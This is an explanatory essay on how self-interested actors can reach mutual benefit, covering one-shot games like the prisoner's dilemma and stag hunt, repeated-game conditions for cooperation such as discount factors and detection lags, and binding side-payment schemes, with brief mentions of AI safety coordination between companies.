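# Mutual Benefit and Cooperation Among Self-Interested Actors

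## What is mutual benefit, and how can self-interest miss it?

A mutual benefit is a change that leaves every party better off, judged by that party's own preferences. Trade is a familiar example, since the buyer would rather have the goods than the money and the seller would rather have the money. Yet self-interested actors often miss such gains, sometimes knowingly. Herders overgraze a shared pasture, and rival states spend heavily on weapons that only offset each other. Philosophers have asked why since at least the eighteenth century, later joined by economists and political scientists. The question has become practical in AI safety, where many people argue that competing companies or states would each benefit if they adopted safety measures or slowed down together.

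Most of the analysis uses game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each actor's result also depends on what the others do. The relevant branch, non-cooperative game theory, covers actors who cannot sign binding contracts. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) gives the example of firms in an industry where antitrust law forbids agreements on prices. No court would enforce such an agreement if the firms made one.

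### One table, two firms

A game consists of players, the choices open to each player, an outcome for every combination of choices, and the players' preferences over those outcomes. Preferences matter because players who face the same outcomes but want different things may have reason to act differently. Game theorists represent each player's preferences with payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes from that player's point of view. In the simplest games, only the order of the numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this by numbering three bundles of goods 3, 2 and 1, and then showing that 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million describe the same preferences.

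The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the example of two construction firms, A and B, that regularly bid for a city's contracts. Each firm can bid high, which keeps profits healthy, or bid low to undercut the other. Neither sees the other's bid before choosing its own. In each cell, Firm A's payoff comes first.

| | Firm B bids high | Firm B bids low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A bids high** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
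| **Firm A bids low** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bidding high counts as cooperating with the other firm, and bidding low as defecting. If Firm B bids high, Firm A gets 3 by bidding high and 5 by bidding low. If Firm B bids low, Firm A gets 0 by bidding high and 1 by bidding low. Bidding low is therefore Firm A's dominant strategy, meaning the choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so bidding low is dominant for Firm B as well. Both firms bid low and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by bidding high.

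That result is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. At 1, 1, a firm that switches to a high bid drops to 0. No other cell is an equilibrium. At 3, 3, either firm can go from 3 to 5 by undercutting the other, and in the two cells where the bids differ, the firm with 0 can get 1 by bidding low.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and a mutual benefit is the stricter case in which every party gains. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is both. From any of the other three cells, a move that helps one firm hurts the other. So the outcome that both firms' best choices produce is the only one in the table that allows a Pareto improvement.

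A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor tempts each of two prisoners to testify against the other.

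The same encyclopedia entry gives barter as an example of this structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each decides alone whether to hand a cap over. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, a swap gives both of them 3, and no swap leaves both at 1. Whoever keeps one cap and receives the other has 4, while whoever gives a cap and gets nothing has 0. Keeping is dominant, so they do not trade, even though both would gain. Real markets avoid this problem through courts, reputations and face-to-face exchange at shop counters.

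Talking alone does not solve the problem. If the two firms promise each other to bid high, each still gains by undercutting, whether or not it believes the other's promise. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk. Letting one firm bid first, in full view, does not help either. The second firm would bid low whatever it saw, and the first, expecting this, would bid low too. The firms are not confused or unduly suspicious, since each can see from its own payoffs alone that bidding low is better. The outcome can change if the firms expect to meet again, or if something outside the game alters the payoffs.

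### Three other games from the same four numbers

Cooperation can fail in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, shows that small changes in the ranking of its outcomes produce quite different problems. Swapping the two highest payoffs, so that mutual cooperation pays 5 and lone defection 3, produces a stag hunt. Swapping the two lowest payoffs instead, so that mutual defection is the worst outcome, produces the game of chicken. Making both swaps produces a game Bruns calls Concord, in which cooperation is dominant.

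| Game | Defect against a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate against a defector | Nash equilibria | What an argument for cooperation must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both defect | Change the incentives |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect | Supply assurance |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One defects and the other cooperates | Settle who yields |
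| Concord | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both cooperate | Inform |

Pointing out the better outcome doesn't help players in a prisoner's dilemma reach it. The payoffs have to change, and how much of the problem remains depends on the details of the penalty. Suppose the payoffs are money and a firm pays a fine of 3 whenever it undercuts a high bidder. Undercutting now yields 2, which is less than the 3 from matching the high bid, so the firms are in a stag hunt. If the fine instead applies to every low bid, mutual low bidding yields minus 2, and bidding high becomes dominant.

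The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their places, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each wants to cooperate if the others will, but may doubt that they will. How much doubt a player can tolerate depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other player will cooperate is above one in three. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so the chance must be above three in four. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If a hunter needs ten partners and is 95 per cent sure of each one independently, the chance that all ten will hold their places is only about 60 per cent, which is below the three in four needed in that version.

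Promises help more here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects cooperation wants to keep its word. But with the payoffs in the table, a player who secretly plans to defect still has a reason to promise cooperation, since it gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if not. If a hare is worth 3 whatever the other player does, that reason disappears and the promise is more believable. Moving first works better than talking, because once one hunter has visibly gone after the stag, the other's best reply is to join in.

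In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. No strategy is dominant, and as W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* notes, each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Even the lopsided outcome of 5 and 1 is better for both drivers than the crash at 0, 0, so an unequal deal can benefit both, but they disagree about who takes the 1. With these payoffs, a driver does better to keep going whenever the chance that the other will swerve is above one in three. A vivid account of the crash therefore has opposing effects, because it gives each driver a reason to swerve and also a reason to expect that the other will. An argument for cooperation has to settle who yields or find a way to keep both drivers to an even split.

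Concord needs the least help to produce cooperation, because cooperating is each actor's dominant strategy. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) describes governments that believe free trade is best for their own country whatever other countries do, and so will open their markets without a treaty. If an actor in a game like this is not cooperating, it has probably misjudged its own payoffs, and showing it the mistake should be enough to change its choice.

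Oye also offers two comparisons as a first check. A mutual benefit exists only if the actors prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They need coordination to reach it only if each prefers defecting alone to cooperating alone. The free-trading governments fail the second test because they would rather be open alone than protectionist alone, and Oye calls their situation harmony. Passing the second test does not prove that coordination is needed, however. Players in Concord get 3 for defecting alone and only 1 for cooperating alone, yet they cooperate without any agreement because cooperating is their best reply to either choice. When even one actor prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, the first test fails, and Oye calls the situation deadlock. For example, if two states would both rather race to build arms than limit them, limiting arms offers them no mutual benefit.

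Deadlock is easy to overlook because from outside it resembles a missed opportunity. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts between states that scholars had used them to explain. Oye draws a rule from this. Researchers who see conflict should check for deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common gain, and those who see cooperation should check for harmony before crediting the parties with resisting temptation. The rule is a good one because the absence of an agreement is only weak evidence that a good agreement was possible.

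### Self-interest is not selfishness

"Self-interested" in this literature means acting on one's own preferences, whatever they are. Bonanno illustrates this with a British television game in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each choose to split or steal a $100,000 prize. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The usual advice is to steal, because stealing never leaves a player with less money than splitting would. Bonanno points out that this advice assumes Sarah cares only about her own winnings. If she would rather share the money than have it all, and would rather Steven had it than nobody, then splitting is her best choice whatever he does. The game therefore can't be solved until her preferences are specified.

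Generosity towards third parties, however, does not prevent a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory describes two saintly women, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá. An aid agency gives most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and least if each nominates her own. Each woman does better for her children by nominating her own city whatever the other does, so both do this and the agency gives the smallest donation.

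The English economist Philip Wicksteed held in 1910 that "non-tuism", rather than egoism, characterises a business dealing (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on "non-tuism" in economic relations*). Martin (2026) explains that egoists consider only themselves, while non-tuists "may consider anyone but you". A charity that haggles over the price of grain is non-tuist towards the grain merchant, however kind its purpose.

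If players care about each other, their payoffs should already include that concern. Prisoners who would rather serve extra years than betray a partner are not in a prisoner's dilemma, so assuming nicer players replaces the dilemma with a different game rather than solving it. But if this broad definition counts whatever an actor's behaviour reveals as its preferences, then "it acted in its own interest" is true of everything anyone does and explains nothing. A claim about what cooperation is worth to a company or a state needs evidence about what that company or state wants.

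Some preferences leave no room for mutual benefit. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as noughts and crosses, one player can gain only if the other loses, so no outcome is better for both than any other. The same material stakes can be zero-sum or not, depending on what the players care about. Suppose each construction firm cares only about its lead over the other. Then 3, 3 and 1, 1 both become 0, 0, and the outcomes where only one firm undercuts become 5 for that firm and minus 5 for the other. Undercutting is still dominant, but it no longer leaves both firms worse off than they could have been, because they no longer prefer both earning 3 to both earning 1.

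### Four claims inside "win-win"

Bruns uses "win-win" strictly, for an outcome that gives each player its best payoff. In negotiation and politics, people use the term much more loosely and often conflate four claims, some of which can be true when others are false.

In one sense, an outcome is mutually beneficial when it leaves every party better off than the alternative would. Suppose two construction firms each get a payoff of 3 if neither undercuts the other, and 1 in a price war. A deal not to undercut benefits both firms if the alternative is a price war. But a firm that is already undercutting a passive rival gets 5, so it would lose by accepting the same deal.

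Another test is whether each party would keep to the outcome once there. In a game played once, an outcome passes if it is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test, even though it is better for everyone than mutual defection. An outcome can also be stable but worse for everyone than an available alternative, as mutual defection is in a stag hunt.

Even when a mutually beneficial equilibrium exists, the parties may not be able to reach it from where they are. Hunters who have all settled on hares would be better off hunting the stag together and would stick with it, but any hunter who switches alone goes hungry. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no rule for how players adjust their behaviour over time can meet a short list of minimal conditions and lead to Nash equilibrium in every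 game. The theorem concerns games in general, so it does not imply that two hunters must stay stuck, but it does mean that a path to a good equilibrium has to be shown separately from its existence.

Finally, the payoff table covers only the players, so it can't show that an outcome is good for people outside the game, though "win-win" suggests it is. If the two firms manage to keep both bids high, each earns 3 instead of 1, and the city pays more for its schools and roads.

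## When does repeated dealing make cooperation pay?

In a single auction, each of the two construction firms does better to bid low, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. If they expect to keep bidding against each other, a firm that bids low today can lose the other's cooperation in later auctions. Whether the threat of that loss deters a low bid depends mainly on how much the firm cares about later contracts and how quickly its rival can find out and respond.

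### The price of one low bid

A firm's discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. It reflects both the firm's impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If a firm values money in the next round at 95 per cent of money today, and sees a 90 per cent chance of another contract, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A payoff two rounds away is multiplied by δ², one three rounds away by δ³, and so on.

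Suppose both firms follow a strategy known as grim trigger. Each bids high until either firm bids low, and after that bids low for ever. A firm that keeps bidding high gets 3 in every round, and 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Bidding high is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

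δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a firm gains by undercutting once, and the denominator is the gap between the payoff from undercutting and the payoff in the price war that follows. When the condition holds, the firms have a self-enforcing agreement, which each firm keeps because doing so is in its interest, without a court to enforce it.

A discount factor of 1/2 is a low threshold for most businesses. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), converts discount factors into interest rates, and by that conversion 1/2 corresponds to 100 per cent per round. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, reaches the same figure from a different payoff table and concludes that only extremely impatient players would be tempted to defect. That conclusion is reasonable if rounds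 last months, but less reassuring if a round lasts ten years or the relationship may soon end. A perfectly patient firm that sees only a 40 per cent chance of another contract has a discount factor of 0.4, so it will undercut.

### When the other side finds out late

So far a firm sees a low bid at once and can answer it in the next round. Often the discovery takes longer. Let the detection lag, L, be the number of rounds in which a defector collects 5 before the other firm can respond, so that L is 1 in the case above. With a longer lag, the defector gets 5 for L rounds and 1 from then on. Cooperation now requires

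3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^L) + δ^L, which simplifies to δ^L ≥ 1/2.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a lag of six rounds is just short enough to deter undercutting, since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, which is above 0.5. A lag of seven rounds gives 0.48, which makes undercutting profitable. More patient firms can tolerate a much longer lag, up to 68 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99.

Deterrence depends on the discount factor over the whole detection lag, δ^L. Two firms that switch from monthly to weekly auctions but still need six months to discover a secret price cut are no better able to deter one. But faster detection helps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, cutting the lag from eight rounds to four raises δ^L from 0.43 to 0.66, which makes the agreement worth keeping. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, which can use a new model internally before their rivals know about it.

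*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves a general version. If news of a move arrives at most K rounds late, the players can split the rounds into K + 1 separate games and play each game every (K + 1)th round. With news one round late, for instance, they play one game in the odd rounds and another in the even rounds, so both know what happened last time in a game before they play it again. Each game is then free of lag, but its rounds are further apart, so its discount factor is δ^(K+1). Since L equals K + 1, this is the condition derived above. Sufficiently patient players can therefore cooperate despite any lag that has an upper limit. Under further assumptions, the paper extends the result to lags without a limit and to news that occasionally never arrives.

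One player who sees a defection immediately can limit the effect of delays in what others see. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, studies a three-player dilemma in which each player gets 3 if all cooperate, 1 if all defect and 4 for defecting alone. When everyone sees every move immediately, the threshold is 1/3. If players 1 and 3 see each other's moves one round late, while player 2 still sees both and is seen by both immediately, the threshold for players 1 and 3 rises to 0.414, because a defector gets 4, then 2 while only player 2 retaliates, then 1. However long the delay between players 1 and 3, their threshold never exceeds 1/2, because player 2's immediate retaliation cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2. The two construction firms have no such third party, and their threshold climbs towards 1 as the lag grows.

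### The folk theorem

Repeated play can sustain patterns other than steady high bidding. The folk theorem, so named because nobody is sure who first thought of it, describes the whole range. Stating the theorem requires two definitions.

A set of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can achieve it on average by mixing the outcomes of the one-shot game. For example, the construction firms can average 2 each by both bidding high half the time and both bidding low the other half. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Each construction firm's minimax payoff is 1, because the worst its rival can do is bid low, and the firm can then get 1 by also bidding low.

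In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state the classical result that, for any feasible and individually rational payoffs, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which the players receive those payoffs on average, if they discount the future sufficiently little. The average is discounted, so earlier rounds weigh more, and the theorem assumes that everyone can see past moves. The proof works like grim trigger. Everyone follows a plan that yields these payoffs until one player departs from it, and the others then hold that player to its minimax payoff forever. A player who departs gains once but loses in every later round, so the total loss is larger than the gain if the player is patient enough.

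In this version, the threat of punishment may not be credible. Holding a rival to its minimax payoff may also hurt the players who do it, and once the defection is in the past they may prefer to drop the matter. A player who foresees this will not be deterred from defecting. Requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium solves the problem, because every player would then want to carry out its threats and promises if the moment came. Ivaldi and colleagues set out the same requirement for competition authorities as two tests. Retaliation must cost the cheating firm enough to deter it, and it must be in the other firms' interest to retaliate.

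Grim trigger's threat is credible because if one firm is going to bid low for ever, the other can do no better than bid low too. Tit-for-tat is a gentler strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, but a patient firm would not carry out its threat. Suppose one firm undercuts once and both then go back to copying each other. They take turns undercutting, so each alternates between 5 and 0, an average of about 2.5. The wronged firm would get 3 a round by ignoring the offence, so it does better not to retaliate. Tit-for-tat is nonetheless famous for winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

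Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the threat of returning permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The threat is always credible because no player can gain by departing from that equilibrium alone. In Fudenberg and Maskin's summary, sufficiently patient players can use this threat to sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that every player prefers to those of the one-shot equilibrium. In the construction game the one-shot equilibrium payoff is 1, the same as the minimax payoff, so Friedman's theorem covers everything that the classical one does.

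In other games, less patient players can cooperate because they can threaten something worse than ordinary competition. *Repeated Games* gives an example due to the economist Dilip Abreu, in which two producers each choose low, medium or high output. Low output from both pays 10 each. Medium output from both is the one-shot equilibrium and pays 7 each, while high output from both floods the market and costs each 15. A producer that secretly moves from low to medium output gets 15 for that round. If the punishment is permanent medium output, the producers need a discount factor of at least 5/8 to sustain low output. If they instead punish by both flooding the market for one round and then returning to low output, 3/5 is enough. Each takes part in the punishment because refusing would bring it 0 at best that round and start the punishment again.

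Real firms have allegedly gone further and punished a single rival. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the European court case Compagnie Maritime Belge, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one competitor's vessels.

Fudenberg and Maskin showed what credible threats can sustain when players discount the future. In two-player games, any feasible and individually rational payoffs are the average payoffs of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor is close enough to 1. After a defection, both players use their minimax strategies against each other for a fixed number of rounds and then resume the original plan. If either player stops punishing early, the punishment starts over.

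With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition. Suppose three players each pick heads or tails, and all three get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so an average payoff of 0.1 each is feasible and individually rational, but it is not sustainable. Whatever the three are doing, at least one can get an expected payoff of 1/4 by switching, and since their payoffs are identical, the others cannot punish that player without punishing themselves equally. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore gives each player at least 1/4. Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases by requiring the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. This makes it possible to slightly reward those who carry out a punishment afterwards without rewarding the offender too. Abreu,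 Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, later showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have payoffs that are the same up to a change of scale and starting point.

The condition that players' interests differ matters less for cooperation than it may seem. The coin game shows that some bad outcomes are hard to sustain when interests coincide, but Friedman's result does not require interests to differ. A large group in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore sustain mutual cooperation if its members are patient and can see one another's moves.

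### A known last round

The argument changes if everyone knows when the dealings will end. Suppose the city announces that it will award exactly 20 contracts. In the twentieth auction, both firms bid low whatever has happened before, because there are no later auctions to consider. In the nineteenth, each firm knows that the other will bid low next time regardless, so it gains nothing by bidding high, and both bid low again. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth auction and so on back to the first. Rasmusen notes that the conclusion doesn't depend on ruling out empty threats, since no Nash equilibrium of the 20-round game produces a high bid in any round.

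If the contracts must end by a fixed deadline, cooperation unravels backward from that deadline even when the firms don't know the exact end date, because the maximum number of rounds left still falls to zero. If the contracts instead have the same chance of ending after every round, the expected number of rounds left never falls, and there is no final round from which the unraveling could start.

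An endless future is not sufficient for cooperation either. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) consider a prisoner's dilemma that never ends but whose discount factor starts near 1 and falls gradually towards 1/2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0. If lone defection gives 5, grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 3/5, and the factor eventually falls below that. Nobody cooperates after that date, so cooperation unravels backwards from it, as it would from a known last round. If lone defection gives 4, the threshold is 1/2, and cooperation survives because the same falling discount factor never reaches it.

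Cooperation can also survive a known last round if the one-shot game has more than one equilibrium. *Repeated Games* works through a two-player game played exactly twice, with the options labelled X, Y and Z here.

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One plays X** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **One plays Y** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **One plays Z** | 6, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

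The best joint outcome, 5 each, is not an equilibrium, because either player can get 6 by switching to Z. Both playing Y and both playing Z are equilibria, worth 4 and 1 to each player. The players can therefore agree to play X in the first round, then Y in the second if both kept to X, and Z if either did not. Keeping the agreement gives each player 5 + 4δ, and breaking it gives 6 + δ, so keeping it is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/3. The second-round punishment is credible because Z is each player's best reply to Z. Benoît and Krishna generalise this result, showing that if every player gets different payoffs in different one-shot equilibria, long finite games support the full range of folk-theorem outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so its players cannot punish a defection by switching to a worse equilibrium in the last round.

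Doubt about the other player can also make cooperation pay. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) wanted to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for a while even when they know which round is the last. In their model, one player is nearly certain that its opponent is an ordinary self-interested actor but allows a small probability that the opponent can play only tit-for-tat. An ordinary opponent then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because departing from it reveals that the opponent is self-interested, and both players then defect until the end. The doubtful player also has a reason to cooperate, since in a long game even a small chance of many rounds of mutual cooperation outweighs the loss from being exploited once.

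Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds containing any defection has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. They also consider equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated, meaning that no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. With the construction firms' payoffs converted to their model's scale, neither firm defects in such an equilibrium while more than 3 + 6/q rounds remain. If q is 10 per cent, that is 63 rounds, so firms facing 1,000 contracts would bid high for at least the first 937. With 20 contracts, the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation, but the bound is loose and cooperation may last longer than it implies.

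Whether doubt can sustain cooperation depends on the kind of doubt. If only one firm suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation for its own sake, and both know the suspecting firm's payoffs, both defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, long cooperation becomes one of several equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin later showed that a theorist who is free to choose the form of the supposed irrationality can obtain almost any individually rational outcome in a long finite game, however small the doubt. So the model explains how cooperation could survive a deadline better than it predicts when it will. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* considers doubt about the number of rounds instead, and finds that cooperation becomes possible when that number falls only slightly short of common knowledge. Common knowledge is a strong requirement because both players must know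 the number, know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

### Price wars without cheating

Monitoring may be fast but unreliable. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to restrict output but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a rival overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms keep output low until the price drops below an agreed trigger price, then all compete normally for a fixed period before restricting output again.

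In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Every firm can work out that the low price was nobody's fault, but if they overlooked it, overproducing would carry no risk and each of them would start doing it. Green and Porter showed that recurring price wars can be part of how collusion works, whereas economists had tended to read them as a sign that attempts to collude kept failing.

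Noise also changes which punishment is best, because permanent punishment loses much of the gain from cooperation when mistakes are common. Suppose the construction firms have a discount factor of 0.9 and always detect undercutting, but in 5 per cent of honest rounds one firm wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, and both firms act on it. Under grim trigger, the first false alarm ends cooperation for good, on average after 20 rounds, and the firms' discounted average payoff is about 2.4. If they instead fight a two-round price war and then start afresh, the average is about 2.8. Two rounds is the shortest price war that deters cheating.

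The problem disappears when moves are public. Green and Porter point out that firms bidding for publicly announced contracts can see at once when someone bids out of turn. They mention that makers of high-voltage switchgear used the phases of the moon to decide whose turn it was to submit the low bid.

### More players

Cooperation tends to get harder as the number of participants grows, and Ivaldi and colleagues use a simple market to show one reason. Suppose n identical firms charge the same high price and split the profit equally, so each gets 1/n of it per round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Keeping the high price pays only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. With more firms, each one earns a smaller share by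 keeping the high price and can take a larger share from the others by undercutting them.

Slow detection makes cooperation even harder to sustain. If a cheating firm keeps the whole market for L rounds, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n, so the firms can tolerate a lag of at most ln(1 − 1/n) / ln δ rounds.

| Discount factor | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 rounds | 1 round | 1 round | cooperation fails |
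| 0.90 | 6 rounds | 3 rounds | 2 rounds | 1 round |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds | 7 rounds | 4 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds | 40 rounds | 22 rounds | 10 rounds |

Agreements are harder to sustain between unequal firms, because even the firm with the least to lose must have enough reason to comply. A firm with a fifth of the market needs a discount factor of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for each firm in an equally divided two-firm market. The prospect of new entrants also weakens an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that if firms expect entrants to wipe out their profits before long, they have little left to lose from a price war.

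A large number of players does not by itself prevent cooperation. In the dilemma Kinateder analyses, a lone defector gets 4 instead of the 3 from cooperating, and the threshold with immediate observation is 1/3, regardless of the number of players. The threshold rises in the market example because a cheating firm gains more when there are more rivals to take customers from.

### Forgiving and starting again

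Subgame perfection rules out punishments that a single player would gain by abandoning, but not those that the players would gain by abandoning together. After a defection under grim trigger, the construction firms would each earn 1 a round forever, so both would prefer to agree to forget the defection and return to earning 3. Game theorists call this renegotiation. If both firms expect it, the threat of punishment doesn't deter undercutting, because a firm that undercuts earns 5 once and then 3 a round as before.

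One solution is a punishment that the injured firm doesn't want to cancel. Suppose that after a low bid, the offender must bid high in the next round while the other firm bids low, and that both then return to high bids. The injured firm gets 5 in the penalty round, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving, so it will insist on the penalty. The offender gets 0. If it bids low instead, it gets 1 but still faces the penalty afterwards, so it does better to accept the penalty at once as long as δ is at least 1/3. Under this rule, undercutting gains a firm 2 today and loses it 3 in the next round, so it is unprofitable if δ is at least 2/3. The firms must be more patient than under grim trigger, which required a δ of only 1/2, but the agreement holds even when they are free to talk.

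*Repeated Games* describes a related arrangement that favours the injured party even more. If one of Abreu's two producers cheats, the punishment can be one bad round followed by a permanent division of the market that gives the cheat 3 a round and the other producer 15. The injured producer then has no wish to return to the original 10 each.

### Too many equilibria

Repeated play makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Low bids in every round remain a subgame-perfect equilibrium for the construction firms however patient they are, since a firm that expects low bids forever can only lose by bidding high. Lopsided arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose Firm A always bids high, while Firm B alternates between bidding high and undercutting. If either firm departs from this pattern, both bid low forever. Firm A averages about 1.5 a round and Firm B about 4. With a discount factor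 of 0.9, Firm A still does best to keep to the pattern, because if it departs, it will earn only 1 in each later round.

In some equilibria, players do worse than if they had never cooperated. In Abreu's output game, patient producers can sustain average payoffs below the 7 each would get from one-shot competition, because each fears a harsher punishment if it deviates. *Repeated Games* comments that the folk theorem ends up "explaining too much". Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, extends the point from payoffs to behaviour. Over any finite stretch of an endless game, perfect equilibrium rules out hardly anything an observer might see. Watching two rivals cooperate or feud for a long time therefore does little to confirm or refute the theory.

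Ivaldi and colleagues accept this limit in their advice to competition officials. They write that economic theory can help identify which features of an industry make collusion easier, but is little help in predicting whether firms will reach a collusive equilibrium, or which one. Whether they reach one may depend partly on someone proposing it. Green and Porter accepted that firms could in principle adopt their trigger-price scheme without communicating. But the two economists thought it more natural to assume an explicit agreement, because the firms would have to settle on the same trigger price and the same length of price war.

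## What can make cooperation pay in a game played once?

Two construction firms that will bid against each other only once cannot punish a low bid in a later auction. They can still get 3 each, instead of 1, if something changes the game before they bid. For instance, they might sign a contract that penalizes low bids, or leave the bidding to computer programs that each side can inspect. These devices all need someone or something to hold the players to their word, and they differ mainly in who or what does this.

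### Paying the other side for a defection

Suppose the payoffs are money, and Firm A makes a binding promise to pay Firm B 2.5 if Firm A bids low. If Firm B bids high, Firm A now gets 3 by bidding high and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by bidding low. If Firm B bids low, Firm A gets 0 by bidding high and 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 by bidding low. Bidding high is now Firm A's dominant strategy. Any promised payment above 2 has this effect, because without the promise, bidding low instead of high gains Firm A 2 if Firm B bids high and 1 if Firm B bids low.

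If both firms make the promise, the table becomes:

| | Firm B bids high | Firm B bids low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A bids high** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Firm A bids low** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Both firms bid high, and neither has to pay. A court could enforce the promises, or a third party could hold a deposit from each firm. Competition law prohibits this bargain, but the same arithmetic applies to lawful ones.

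The firms may still not make these promises. If Firm B has already bound itself, Firm A does better to promise nothing, because Firm B will bid high regardless and Firm A can undercut it and get 5. Each firm would therefore prefer that only the other face a penalty.

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied what happens when players choose such payments freely. In their model, all players first announce binding promises to pay each other amounts that depend on what everyone does, and then play the game. Everyone knows the payoffs, contracts cost nothing and enforcement is perfect. Jackson and Wilkie proved that the players often still miss the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total payoff, because each player designs its promises to change the game in its own favour. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, had expected bargaining under these conditions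 to be efficient.

Their test uses a player's "solo payoff", what the player could secure if only that player could make promises. In a two-player game, an outcome can survive only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. A player getting less could announce payments that cancel the other's promises and add the ones it prefers.

In the construction game, Firm A could offer Firm B slightly more than 1 for bidding high, while planning to bid low itself. Firm B would accept, since a low bid would earn it only 1, and Firm A would keep almost 4 of its 5. Firm B could do the same to Firm A. Each firm could therefore get almost 4 by making this offer, or almost 8 in total, but the firms can earn at most 6 between them, so mutual high bidding cannot survive. Jackson and Wilkie find that in every equilibrium of games like this, players choose their offers at random.

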